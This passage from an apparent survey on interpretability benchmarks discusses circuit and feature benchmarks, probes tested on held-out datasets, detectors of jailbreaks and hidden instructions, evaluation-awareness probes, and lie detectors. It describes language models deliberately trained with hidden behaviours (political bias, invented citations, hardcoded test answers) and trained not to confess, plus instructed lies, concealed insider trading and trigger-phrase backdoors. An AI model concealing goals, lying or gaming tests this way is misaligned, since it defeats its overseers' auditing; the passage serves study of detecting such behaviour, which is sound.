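| Method for ranking connections | CMD on IOI, GPT-2 (0 is best) | CMD on IOI, Gemma 2 (0 is best) | AUROC on the planted IOI circuit (1 is best) |
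|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Attribution patching, average activations | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, activations from the changed input | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Patching with average activations gives by far the worst CMD of the four real methods, but it recovers the planted circuit better than two of them. This is possibly because the CMD evaluation replaces components with activations from the changed input, which may favour methods that also used those activations to rank connections. One small planted circuit isn't enough to show which ranking of the methods would hold for the true circuits of larger models, but the mismatch is a reason not to treat a good faithfulness score as proof that a method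 has found the right parts.

Arad and colleagues organized a competition on MIB, and three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. Combining several rankings into a single ranking improved CPR. Another team did well on CMD by recomputing the importance scores on resampled training data and dropping connections whose effect changed sign. No method won on both measures. Results could also vary greatly between models. A method that traces whole paths through the network had a CMD of 0.02 for IOI in GPT-2, close to perfect, but 0.57 for the same task in Qwen 2.5, where a random ranking gets 0.72. The procedure failed to carry over to Qwen 2.5 even though it was used to find the circuit again in that model.

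### MIB: causal variables

The other track follows the logic of DAS. The organizers specify an algorithm for the task, such as two-digit addition with a variable for carrying the one. Entrants submit a featurizer, which is an alignment map like those of Sutter and colleagues, and a list of the coordinates that are supposed to hold the variable. Submissions are scored by IIA, which counts an output as correct if it matches what the algorithm predicts after a swap.

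Mueller and colleagues found that DAS generally did best and that SAE features did no better than neurons, by which they mean the individual coordinates of the activation. They trained one mask to select which neurons to swap and another to select which SAE features. On the multiple-choice task in Gemma 2, IIA for the variable representing the answer itself, averaged across layers, was 95% with DAS, 84% with selected neurons, 73% with selected SAE features and 61% when they swapped the whole activation. On the RAVEL data, which this track includes as an extra task, neurons and SAE features were often within two or three points of each other. For the carry variable in Gemma 2, however, DAS averaged 31%, compared with 33% for neurons and 32% for SAE features.

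The comparison is a fair guide to which tool to use when labelled pairs are available. It is less informative about whether SAE features are real, because DAS is trained to optimize nearly the same quantity that the benchmark scores, while the SAE learned its dictionary before the task was chosen. If the variable is spread over many SAE features, a mask must also find all of them.

In the competition, one team improved on DAS with non-linear featurizers, raising the average IIA for a city's country on Llama 3.1 from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that such a featurizer may be computing the variable itself rather than finding it in the model. Sutter and colleagues could detect this problem only by testing on new names.

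Each MIB task comes with training, validation and public test data, and IOI, arithmetic, multiple choice and ARC also have a private test set. Entrants upload their circuits or featurizers, and the organizers run them. For most of these tasks, the private examples are of the same kind as the public ones, so they guard against tuning a method to the test examples but not against shortcuts. The exception is IOI, whose private sentences contain names and objects that do not occur in the public training or test data. But the team with the non-linear featurizers submitted nothing for IOI, so its gains come entirely from tasks without that check. The private set for multiple choice contains only 50 questions, so small differences between methods there mean little.

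### SAEBench and AxBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 200 SAEs on eight measures. Some are standard, such as how well the SAE reconstructs activations. Others have an external standard of correctness, such as whether a few features are enough to classify labelled texts, or whether a researcher can use features to separate attributes on RAVEL. SAEs that scored better on the standard measures did not reliably score better on the others. Matryoshka SAEs, whose training forces the early part of the dictionary to work without the rest, were slightly worse at reconstruction for a given sparsity but much better at separating concepts.

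One of the eight measures includes the kind of shift that would distinguish between the readings of the doctor neuron. The researchers train a classifier on biographies in which profession and gender always go together, such as male professors and female nurses. They then switch off the SAE features that seem to carry gender and test the classifier on data with all four combinations. If the features separate gender from profession, accuracy on profession should rise. The test covers only shortcuts that the researchers built in.

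*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares many kinds of methods at detecting a concept in a text and at steering a model to write about it. A language model writes texts with and without a given concept, so each text's label is known from how it was generated. The benchmark scores detection by AUROC. For steering, a language model grades whether the output contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The direction between the average activations of texts with and without the concept was among the best detectors. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model better than any intervention on activations. SAEs were not competitive on either task.

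The concepts in AxBench come from automatically written labels for SAE features. An SAE feature that responds to something real but has the wrong label therefore scores badly, and the benchmark doesn't distinguish it from a feature that responds to nothing in particular. The steering tests use new instructions, but the same process generates both the training and test texts for detection. The detection results therefore show which method learns a concept best from synthetic examples, but not which would still recognize it in ordinary text.

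### AuditBench: planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted behaviours instead of circuits. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations on AI safety. The task is to discover the behaviour without being told what it is, which is closer to auditing a new model than finding the circuit for a known task is.

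The researchers varied the training because how a behaviour is trained into a model could affect how easy it is to find. Some models learned from conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, others from 40,000 documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, either by fine-tuning on transcripts with the confessions edited out or by a stricter method, KTO, that also penalizes the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

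An automated investigator, run by Claude Haiku 4.5, questions the model and can use one additional tool. It then submits ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any of them describes the planted behaviour. The score is the share of successful investigations out of 16 for each combination of model and tool. Because one correct guess out of ten is enough, the score measures whether an investigator can find the behaviour, not how far one could trust its report.

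With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It has a helper model write many openings for raw text and lets the audited model continue them outside the chat format. Tools that look inside the model did less well:

| Planted by, hidden by | Effect of tools that use activations, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|
| Documents, edited transcripts | Success rises from 40.2% to 46.9% |
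| Conversations, edited transcripts | Roughly no change, at about 34% |
| Documents, KTO | Success falls by 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations, KTO | Success falls by 3.8 percentage points |

These are averages over five tools, including SAEs, two kinds of steering vector, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words. The oracles were among the more useful tools. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%. Models steered this way often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued those false leads.

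Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that a benchmark with a single kind of training would give false confidence in tools that fail on harder models. Another, simpler reason to expect a gap is that they developed the tools on 12 models, covering six of the behaviours, which had all learned not to confess from edited transcripts. The KTO models are therefore strictly out-of-domain for the tools, and the gains disappeared there. The models trained on edited transcripts include the development models. The main success for SAEs came on one of these development models, where the investigator found a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with the tool, up from 1 of 16 without it. Separate results for the remaining eight behaviours would be useful.

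AuditBench measures a tool together with its user, so a tool can score low even when it finds relevant evidence. For a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator then asked generic questions about coding and missed the behaviour. A better investigator could change the ranking of the tools.

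Across the suites, tests on data outside the fitting distribution are uncommon and mostly small:

| Suite | Source of the right answer | Score | Type of shift tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | Known facts about entities | Target attribute changes, others stay | New entities, new sentence templates |
| InterpBench | Planted circuit | Recovery of the circuit's connections | None |
| MIB, circuits | The model's own behaviour; one planted circuit | CPR, CMD; AUROC for the planted circuit | New names and objects, for IOI only |
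| MIB, causal variables | Output predicted by a specified algorithm | IIA | The same, for IOI only |
| SAEBench | Labels in existing datasets, for some measures | Eight separate measures | A broken correlation, in one measure |
| AxBench | Concept requested when generating the text | AUROC; grades from a language model | New instructions, for steering only |
| AuditBench | Planted behaviour | Share of successful investigations | New behaviours and new ways of hiding them |

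### Two warnings about scores

Many scores for SAE features are not checked against a known correct answer. In automated interpretation, for example, a language model uses a feature's written description to predict which other texts will activate the feature, and accurate predictions count as evidence that it is interpretable. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to transformers of various sizes with randomized weights. In many settings, both the interpretability scores and the reconstruction scores were close to those for trained models.

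A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the text. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe whether or not the network has been trained. The description may be accurate, but its score doesn't show that the feature is part of anything the model has learned to compute. To make that claim, a researcher needs to run the same procedure on a random network and report the difference.

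A baseline matters even more when the data change, as Chrysostomou and Aletras showed in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022). They examined an older kind of explanation, which highlights the words that mattered most for a classifier's decision. One common measure of faithfulness deletes the highlighted words and records how far the classifier's confidence falls. Another keeps only those words and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Across five methods and six datasets, explanations often scored higher out of domain than in domain, which, taken literally, would mean they were more faithful on unfamiliar text.

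They considered this misleading and recommended comparing each score with the score for randomly chosen words. Suppose that in domain, deleting the highlighted words lowers the classifier's confidence by 0.30 and deleting random words lowers it by 0.10, while out of domain the drops are 0.40 and 0.35. The raw score is higher out of domain, but deleting the highlighted words now has only slightly more effect than deleting random ones, compared with three times the effect in domain. The classifier may simply be fragile on unfamiliar text, so that deleting almost anything lowers its confidence.

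The same could happen to circuits or steering vectors, whose scores also depend on how easily the model's output changes. MIB includes random circuits, whose CMD lies between 0.68 and 0.75 on every ordinary model and task, so the good scores there are hard to attribute to chance. A transfer test needs a random baseline on both datasets, because the baseline score can differ between them.

### Replicating published explanations

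Benchmarks can also take known answers from the literature. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built a system that explains what the parts of a circuit do, and compared its explanations with those in six published analyses. The circuits range from 8 attention heads to 64. The system receives the list of components, so it does not have to find the circuit. For each component, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 forms hypotheses, runs experiments and revises the hypotheses, with 14 tool calls on average. It then groups components with similar functions. GPT-5 matches each explanation to one of the human researchers' published descriptions.

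The agent's explanations often matched the published ones, but a version that ran no experiments and only read a fixed set of results did about equally well. Either the extra experiments added little, or the score could not reflect what they added because it compares only the final descriptions. Random matching also scores well on some tasks. One of the circuits has only two published descriptions, so a judge that chose at random would be right about half the time.

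Haklay and colleagues found further reasons to doubt scores based on agreement with published analyses. An agent may match an analysis because it has memorized it. Claude Opus 4.1 showed signs of having memorized at least one of the analyses, and it could guess others from superficial cues. The published answer may also be incomplete when the agent disagrees with it. An earlier study had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, based on its role in the IOI task. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so the researchers checked 150 examples of general text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label might still be right for IOI sentences, in which case the published description was correct in its own domain but failed to transfer. Scoring the agent against the literature would penalize it for reporting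 this discrepancy.

Replication can therefore expose a system that falls far short of the established results. It can't show that a system that matches them would succeed on a circuit nobody has analysed, which is the only case where the system would be needed. Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that requires no published answer, based on whether components with the same description can functionally replace each other. They present it as a first step that addresses only some of these problems.

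### What planted answers buy and cost

A planted answer avoids both difficulties because it doesn't depend on an expert's judgement or a language model's memory. In the InterpBench models, researchers know which connections belong to the circuit because they planted it. Planted answers can also be used to check other scores. For example, scoring methods against the planted IOI circuit produced a different ranking from CMD. But researchers know for certain only what they planted. Llama 3.3 already had quirks before Sheshadri and colleagues trained it for AuditBench, so an investigator may report a real problem and have it counted as a wrong guess.

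Benchmarks with known answers use networks that are small or artificially trained. InterpBench requires a complete algorithm in advance, which nobody can write down for most of what a large model does. AuditBench uses a model with 70 billion parameters, but each behaviour is planted through a short, narrow round of additional training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small and readable part of the model's representations, which could make planted behaviours easier to find than those that arise during ordinary training. If so, activation-based tools, which already trail the best prompting tools on AuditBench, should do even worse on behaviours that were not planted.

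Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* that the controlled settings of RAVEL, InterpBench and MIB are too simple to reveal much about frontier models. Their own competition uses olympiad mathematics. The field also still lacks a generally accepted benchmark, and Barez and colleagues, who propose an evaluation framework with five dimensions, list benchmarking among its open problems.

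## Tests on held-out datasets: probes and sparse-autoencoder features

The simplest direct test of transfer is to fit a detector on one labelled dataset, freeze it, and score it on another dataset labelled for the same property. This requires no planted circuit or hidden behaviour. The detector can be a probe or an SAE feature, so the test can also be used to compare the two.

SAE features could plausibly transfer to held-out datasets better than probes do. A probe can use any direction that separates its training examples, including shortcuts. An SAE learns its features without labels, before a task is chosen. If one of those features corresponds to a concept the model uses generally, it should respond to that concept in any dataset.

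### Answerability in five datasets

Heindrich and colleagues tested this with their answerability datasets on Google's open-weight model Gemma 2. They trained probes on 2,000 questions about encyclopedia paragraphs and used the same questions to search the SAE dictionary for features that detect answerability. On other questions from that dataset, the probes had an accuracy of about 0.9 at layer 31 and the best single features about 0.8. The probes' lead isn't surprising, since a probe fits a weight for every coordinate of the activation, while a single-feature detector fits only a scale and an offset.

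Neither tool was reliable on the other four datasets. At layer 31, the probe and several features did well on equations with an undefined variable, but both did much worse at layer 20. A few of the top features matched the probe on one-sentence passages. The features did badly on yes/no questions. Some features did well on questions about a celebrity's age, but the probe did badly.

The celebrity result should not count against the probe, because even a perfect detector of whether a passage contains the answer would score at chance on that dataset. A feature that does well on both that dataset and encyclopedia questions must respond to something else, perhaps to whether the model can answer.

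Heindrich and colleagues also trained ten probes on different random samples of the encyclopedia questions. The probes had very similar directions, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely. A single probe's transfer score therefore depends partly on which sample it was trained on, and a fair comparison requires fitting each method several times. Rewriting the instructions around the encyclopedia questions in five different ways had little effect on either tool.

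When Heindrich and colleagues repeated the search on each dataset separately, they found for each one a single feature with over 80% accuracy. These accuracies are too high to be luck, because even on the smallest dataset, which has 484 questions, the best of 131,000 uninformative features would reach only about 60%. The search on encyclopedia questions had missed the good features for the yes/no questions, the equations and the celebrities.

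Heindrich and colleagues conclude that the standard search can easily fail even if good features are available. This is true of each dataset separately, but it doesn't show that the dictionary contains one general answerability feature, because a different feature may work in each one. The result therefore fits two of the causes of failure set out earlier, a selection method that misses the general representation and a model that has none. Scoring every feature on all five datasets and looking for the one with the best worst-case accuracy would be one way to decide between them.

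Two simpler remedies did not help. Combining up to five features raised accuracy on the encyclopedia questions but did no better than the best single feature on the other datasets. Training on the yes/no questions instead made almost all results worse. The unanswerable yes/no questions are all mismatched pairs of passage and question, so they cover only one type of unanswerability.

### Eight shifted test sets

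Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes on sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features with probes on the model's activations. They used 113 classification datasets and made or borrowed a shifted test set for eight of them. Three of the shifts changed the language, three altered the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two used deliberately extreme versions of standard tests of grammar and entailment. The SAE probe was a logistic regression on the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. A plain logistic regression on the model's activations generally transferred better.

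They thought the SAE probe's losses might come from spurious features or from relevant features that themselves failed on the new data. To test the first explanation, they had one language model describe the eight main features for each of three tasks and another rank the descriptions by relevance. Dropping the low-ranked features raised the out-of-domain AUROC on two of the tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052. The shift had lowered it by much more than that, so spurious features were not the main cause of the losses.

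In one task, a probe had to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". The best sparse-autoencoder feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", reached an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations. Kantamneni and colleagues then translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. Someone who read only the English texts that activate the feature would have no reason to doubt its description.

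Readable features did have one practical use, which was to help Kantamneni and colleagues find a shortcut in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. A feature that fires mainly on punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, which led them to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They could have found this without an SAE, because an ordinary probe was also most active on punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text.

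A second case is clearer evidence for SAEs. About a quarter of the labels in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences were wrong, according to a vote of three language models. Kantamneni and colleagues trained three detectors on the original labels and tested them against the vote. All three had about the same overall accuracy. But on the mislabelled sentences, a single SAE feature did better than a probe on 128 features, which in turn did considerably better than a plain probe. Detectors that could adapt less to the training labels seem to have reproduced fewer of their mistakes. Since its overall accuracy was about the same, the single feature must have done somewhat worse than the other two on the correctly labelled sentences.

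An SAE detector also depends on the text used to train the SAE's dictionary. Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that whether an SAE had a usable feature for refusal depended on this text, and Heindrich and colleagues cite earlier work in which a detector could be weaker when the SAE's data and the probe's data had different formats. A test set can therefore be in-domain for the labelled examples and out-of-domain for the dictionary, or the reverse. Studies that report only the labelled examples don't show whether the test set is out-of-domain for the dictionary.

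### Leaving one dataset out

A test on one pair of datasets gives a result that may depend on the pair. With several datasets, a researcher can use each in turn as the test set. This protocol is leave-one-dataset-out (LODO). For datasets $D_1, \dots, D_K$, the score on dataset $i$ is

$$\text{LODO}_i = \text{Metric}\big(f_{\mathcal{D} \setminus D_i},\, D_i\big),$$

where $f_{\mathcal{D} \setminus D_i}$ is a detector trained on all the datasets except $D_i$. Ordinary cross-validation instead shuffles the examples from all the datasets together, so every test example has close relatives in the training data.

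In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works at the security vendor Zenity, applied LODO to detectors of malicious prompts. His 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts: requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in documents or tool outputs, attempts to extract secret information, and harmless prompts. For the test, he merged one very small dataset into another, leaving 17. The detector is a linear probe on the activation at the last token of the user's message.

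| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, LODO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The four models are practically tied under cross-validation, but the two larger ones are clearly ahead under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation. Results also vary widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On one dataset of attacks on tool-using agents, the probe on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

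Much of the problem comes from the benchmark's composition. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe that can identify one of these datasets can also predict the label. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time from SAE features and 89.1% of the time from raw activations. Single-class datasets explain only part of the problem, because accuracy under LODO was still 12.5 percentage points lower than under cross-validation across the five datasets with a reasonable mixture of both classes.

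The pooled AUROC of 0.912 compares scores from different classifiers, because LODO uses a separate one for each held-out dataset. A dataset with only one class has no AUROC of its own. The classifiers' scores may be scaled differently, and Fomin reports that the best threshold varied widely between held-out datasets. Part of the drop may come from these shifts in scale rather than from ranking attacks and harmless prompts incorrectly. The shifts are still a problem for a monitor with a fixed threshold, but recalibration could correct them.

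The LODO results are mixed on whether probes work better on SAE features or raw activations. On Llama, the SAE probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.838, against 0.912 for the raw-activation probe, but it was more accurate on nine of the 17 datasets. The raw-activation probe led by about 7 points in weighted accuracy, and about 5 of those points come from one large dataset of hidden instructions, on which it was right 63% of the time and the SAE probe 26%. On Gemma 3 27B, the SAE probe had the higher weighted accuracy, 76.2% against 68.3%. Together with the results from Kantamneni and colleagues, this makes raw-activation probes the safer default, but an SAE probe may still do better on a particular model.

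Fomin tried to remove information about dataset identity from the activations by deleting the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, then retrained. Accuracy under LODO fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Accuracy on individual datasets changed much more, rising 21 points on one and falling 34 on another. The directions that identify a dataset apparently also carry information about whether a prompt is an attack. Fomin also tried six other standard remedies, such as reweighting the training examples, but none raised accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

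### Which features depend on one dataset

LODO produces one trained classifier per held-out dataset, and Fomin uses these to check individual SAE features. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ in the classifier trained on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is left out. The feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}, \quad \text{clipped to the range } [0, 2].$$

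A retention near 1 means that the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. A retention near 0 means that it loses its weight, or changes sign, without one particular dataset. Two made-up features and three datasets show the calculation:

| | Full weight | Weights with one dataset left out | Smallest ratio | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.8 | 0.76, 0.72, −0.1 | −0.125 | 0 |
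| Feature B | 0.5 | 0.48, 0.45, 0.47 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The usual way to explain why the classifier flagged a prompt is to multiply each feature's activation $z_j$ by its weight and list the largest products. If both features have an activation of 1, feature A contributes 0.8 and comes first, and feature B contributes 0.5. Fomin multiplies by the retention as well:

$$\text{influence}_j = z_j\, w_j\, r_j.$$

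Feature A now contributes 0 and feature B contributes 0.45, so their order reverses. The correction changed the list of the 20 most influential features for about 98% of 1,000 sampled prompts. Fomin leaves it to later work to test whether people find the corrected lists more accurate or more useful.

Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is at most 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama are shortcuts (28%), compared with 44% on Gemma. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the share on Llama from 14% to 56%. Six of the 14 shortcuts fire at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so comparing firing rates would not have identified them as shortcuts.

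Removing all 14 of these features changed the pooled AUROC by only 0.001, because other features took over their role. Fomin therefore does not claim that the 14 cause the loss under LODO.

A sound feature can also have low retention. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that correctly detects that attack will lose its weight when the dataset is left out of training. Two sound features that usually fire together can also trade weight when the training data change. Retention also depends on which other datasets are in the benchmark, because a feature can keep its weight if one of them contains the same kind of attack. This makes values from different benchmarks hard to compare. Retention is most useful for choosing which features to inspect. Someone still has to read the texts that activate each feature and decide whether it tracks an attack or a data source.

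### Held-out data change the ranking

Methods lose different amounts of performance on new data, so in-domain tests don't reliably show which one to use. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) compared probes for detecting unsafe prompts on nine models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters and seven safety benchmarks. They first trained and tested the probes on a mixture of all seven benchmarks, then trained on six and tested on the seventh, which is LODO under another name.

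The useful comparison is between two ways of choosing a direction at each layer. One is the class-mean direction, the difference between the average activation on safe prompts and the average on unsafe prompts:

$$v_\ell = \frac{\mu_\ell^{\text{safe}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{unsafe}}}{\|\mu_\ell^{\text{safe}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{unsafe}}\|}.$$

The other is an ordinary probe, a logistic regression fitted to find the direction that best separates the training examples. In both cases, a second logistic regression combines the scores from all layers. Sim and Park's method, Geometry-Lite, instead condenses the scores into 39 numbers, such as how many layers place the prompt on the unsafe side.

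| Method | AUROC in-domain | AUROC on the held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Best single-layer probe | 0.941 | 0.842 |
| Class-mean directions, all layers | 0.911 | 0.889 |
| Ordinary probes, all layers | 0.954 | 0.889 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 0.898 |

The class-mean directions do worse than the best single layer in-domain, but on held-out benchmarks they clearly beat it and tie with the ordinary probes. Someone who looked only at the in-domain results would discard the class-mean directions.

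A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first encodes the concept, and its mean differs by 2 between the classes, with a standard deviation of 2 within each class. The second encodes a shortcut, with a mean difference of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The class-mean direction is proportional to $(2, 1)$ and relies mainly on the concept. The best linear separator divides each difference by the variance, which gives $(2/4,\ 1/0.0625) = (0.5, 16)$, so it relies almost entirely on the shortcut. If both coordinates are independent and normally distributed within each class, the separator has an AUROC of 0.998 on the training distribution and the class-mean direction has 0.81. Now suppose that on new data the shortcut coordinate has the same mean in both classes and still has a standard deviation of 0.25. The separator's AUROC falls to 0.57,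 while the class-mean direction's falls only to 0.76.

Sim and Park measured how far apart the two classes lie along the directions given by ordinary probes and by class means, in units of the spread within a class. When they held out one of three benchmarks that they had marked as hard before comparing methods, the probes' separation fell by about 70%, from 2.80 on the training benchmarks to 0.85 on the held-out one. The separation along class-mean directions fell only from 1.06 to 0.95, ending slightly higher than the probes'.

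A related method, which scores a prompt by whether it is closer to the safe or the unsafe average, beat the ordinary probe on these hard benchmarks, 0.837 to 0.825, although it had trailed in-domain, 0.883 to 0.950. But an average over a few benchmarks can depend heavily on one of them. Class-mean directions beat ordinary probes on only three of the seven held-out benchmarks, and their advantage on the hard ones comes almost entirely from a set of real user messages, where they scored 0.877 against 0.799.

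*U-Space* provides independent evidence from another task, predicting whether a model's answer is correct. A linear probe did better than the class-mean direction in-domain on all three of the study's models, but worse in transfers between its four question-answering benchmarks. In these transfers, the class-mean direction had an average AUROC of 0.731, 0.687 and 0.686 on the three models, compared with 0.649, 0.659 and 0.616 for the linear probe.

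The class-mean direction does not protect against shortcuts in general, because one with a large mean difference would enter it too. Ordinary probes can also resemble it, since a logistic regression with a strong enough penalty on large weights approaches a class-mean direction, at least when the classes are balanced. Sim and Park used one fixed penalty throughout, so a more heavily penalized probe might transfer just as well. Testing this would show whether the advantage comes from the class means themselves or from fitting the training data less closely.

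### Answer length

Holding out datasets does not expose a shortcut that is present in every dataset, because a detector that relies on it will appear to transfer. Answer length can be such a shortcut. Across the four benchmarks in *U-Space*, the median wrong answer, including the model's reasoning, was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median correct one. Length alone predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.686, about as well as several established measures of uncertainty.

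To control for this, the study sorts the answers into ten bins by length, computes the AUROC within each bin and averages the results, so that every comparison is between answers of similar length. The AUROC of length itself drops to 0.524, close to chance, as intended. The transfer gap does not shrink for two of the supervised methods, the linear probe and Feature-Gaps. A smaller gap might be expected if probes lost accuracy because length means something different on each benchmark. Feature-Gaps looks for a direction in the difference between the model's activations when it is instructed to be honest and when it is instructed to be dishonest.

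| Model | Feature-Gaps: transfer gap | Same, length-matched | Linear probe: transfer gap | Same, length-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.038 | 0.040 | 0.161 | 0.180 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.134 | 0.140 |
| Magistral 1.1 | 0.105 | 0.089 | 0.138 | 0.085 |

Length matching reduced the gap in three of the six cases and increased it in the other three. In most cases it lowered both the in-domain and the transferred scores. For the linear probe on Gemma 4, the in-domain AUROC fell from 0.810 to 0.771 and the transferred AUROC from 0.649 to 0.591.

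Individual pairs of benchmarks show the effect of answer length more clearly. On Gemma 4, a linear probe trained on trivia questions had an AUROC of 0.711 on a broad multiple-choice exam, but only 0.461, slightly worse than guessing, among answers of similar length. The probe had apparently carried over little except a tendency to score short answers higher. On Magistral, matching for length had the opposite effect. A probe trained on olympiad mathematics went from 0.465 to 0.621 on trivia questions, so it did have some information about correctness that differences in length had hidden. These figures come from a single run, and each bin holds at most about a hundred answers, so small differences mean little, though the drop of 0.25 on Gemma 4 is harder to dismiss.

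*U-Space* reports both the matched and unmatched scores. The unmatched score is relevant to catching errors, since a long answer may be a sign that the model was struggling, and an error detector can reasonably use that. The matched score tests only whether the activations contain information about correctness that a token count would miss, which they must if a probe is to be described as detecting the model's uncertainty.

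### Prompt format

Format can mislead probes in the same way. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* criticizes earlier probes for detecting benchmark format rather than whether a prompt is a test. Those probes were trained on ordinary user requests and on benchmark questions, which have numbered options and rigid templates. To separate purpose from format, the study has a language model rewrite real user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. For free-form test prompts, it uses opening lines from a dataset for testing dialogue comprehension.

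One probe, on Llama 3.1 8B, learned from the usual contrast of benchmark questions and user requests, with matched lengths. Another learned from all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as a test:

| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
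| Free-form test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The usual probe classified user requests as tests almost every time they were formatted like one. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone, without the templates, had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than formality. The result was similar at every layer the study examined.

The rewriting model sometimes added an answer to the question, which at first hid a large part of the effect. The probe flagged only 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites when these answers were included, but 94 or 95% after they were removed.

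The repaired probe looks much better, and the study presents it as having learned the difference between testing and use. Its scores are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because its test prompts are a random fifth of the same four sources that supplied its training prompts. The same kind of split inflated the scores on malicious prompts. The free-form test prompts are a particular problem because the opening line of a dialogue contains little to show that it belongs to a test, and the model might reasonably treat it as conversation. A probe that labels every one of these lines as a test may simply recognize the dataset. It may also have learned to recognize the style of the model that rewrote the user requests.

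LODO could settle this. The probe would train on all four kinds of prompt and then be evaluated on benchmarks, conversations and rewrites from sources not used in training. The evaluation set would also include some free-form prompts whose text makes clear that a test is under way.

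## Lie and deception detectors: a case where the concept itself varies

A false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. Whether a statement is a lie therefore depends partly on the model, unlike whether a prompt belongs to a test. A model that names the wrong capital of Australia may be lying or mistaken, and the text is the same in both cases. A model can also lie in different ways, such as inventing a fact, withholding one, or claiming not to know an answer, and a detector fitted to one kind of lie may have learned something specific to it. Researchers have few real examples of the lies that concern them most, in which a capable model conceals a goal it acquired in training. They have to create examples, usually by instructing a model to lie, and then test whether a detector fitted to them transfers.

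### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar and colleagues published Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on several kinds of lie. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers that four open-weight models wrote themselves. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, adopt its definition: a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false, and its belief is whatever it consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie. The benchmark has seven datasets:

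| Dataset | The lie |
|---|---|
| Instructed deception | The model lies because the prompt tells it to |
| Convincing game | The same, as part of a game |
| Insider trading | The model conceals insider trading |
| Harm-pressure choice | Under a harmful framing, the model gives a wrong answer to a hazardous question that it otherwise answers correctly |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | The model denies knowing the answer to such a question |
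| Gender-Secret | A fine-tuned model denies knowing the user's gender |
| Soft-Trigger | A fine-tuned model answers yes/no questions wrongly when the prompt contains a trigger phrase |

Kretschmar and colleagues tested several detectors, including a probe trained on instruction pairs, in which the same statement follows an instruction either to be honest or to deceive. For another detector, they asked the model whether its last response was deceptive, supplied "No" as the answer, and applied a probe to the activation at that word. They also had a language model judge the transcripts, and trained a probe on the benchmark itself to estimate an upper bound.

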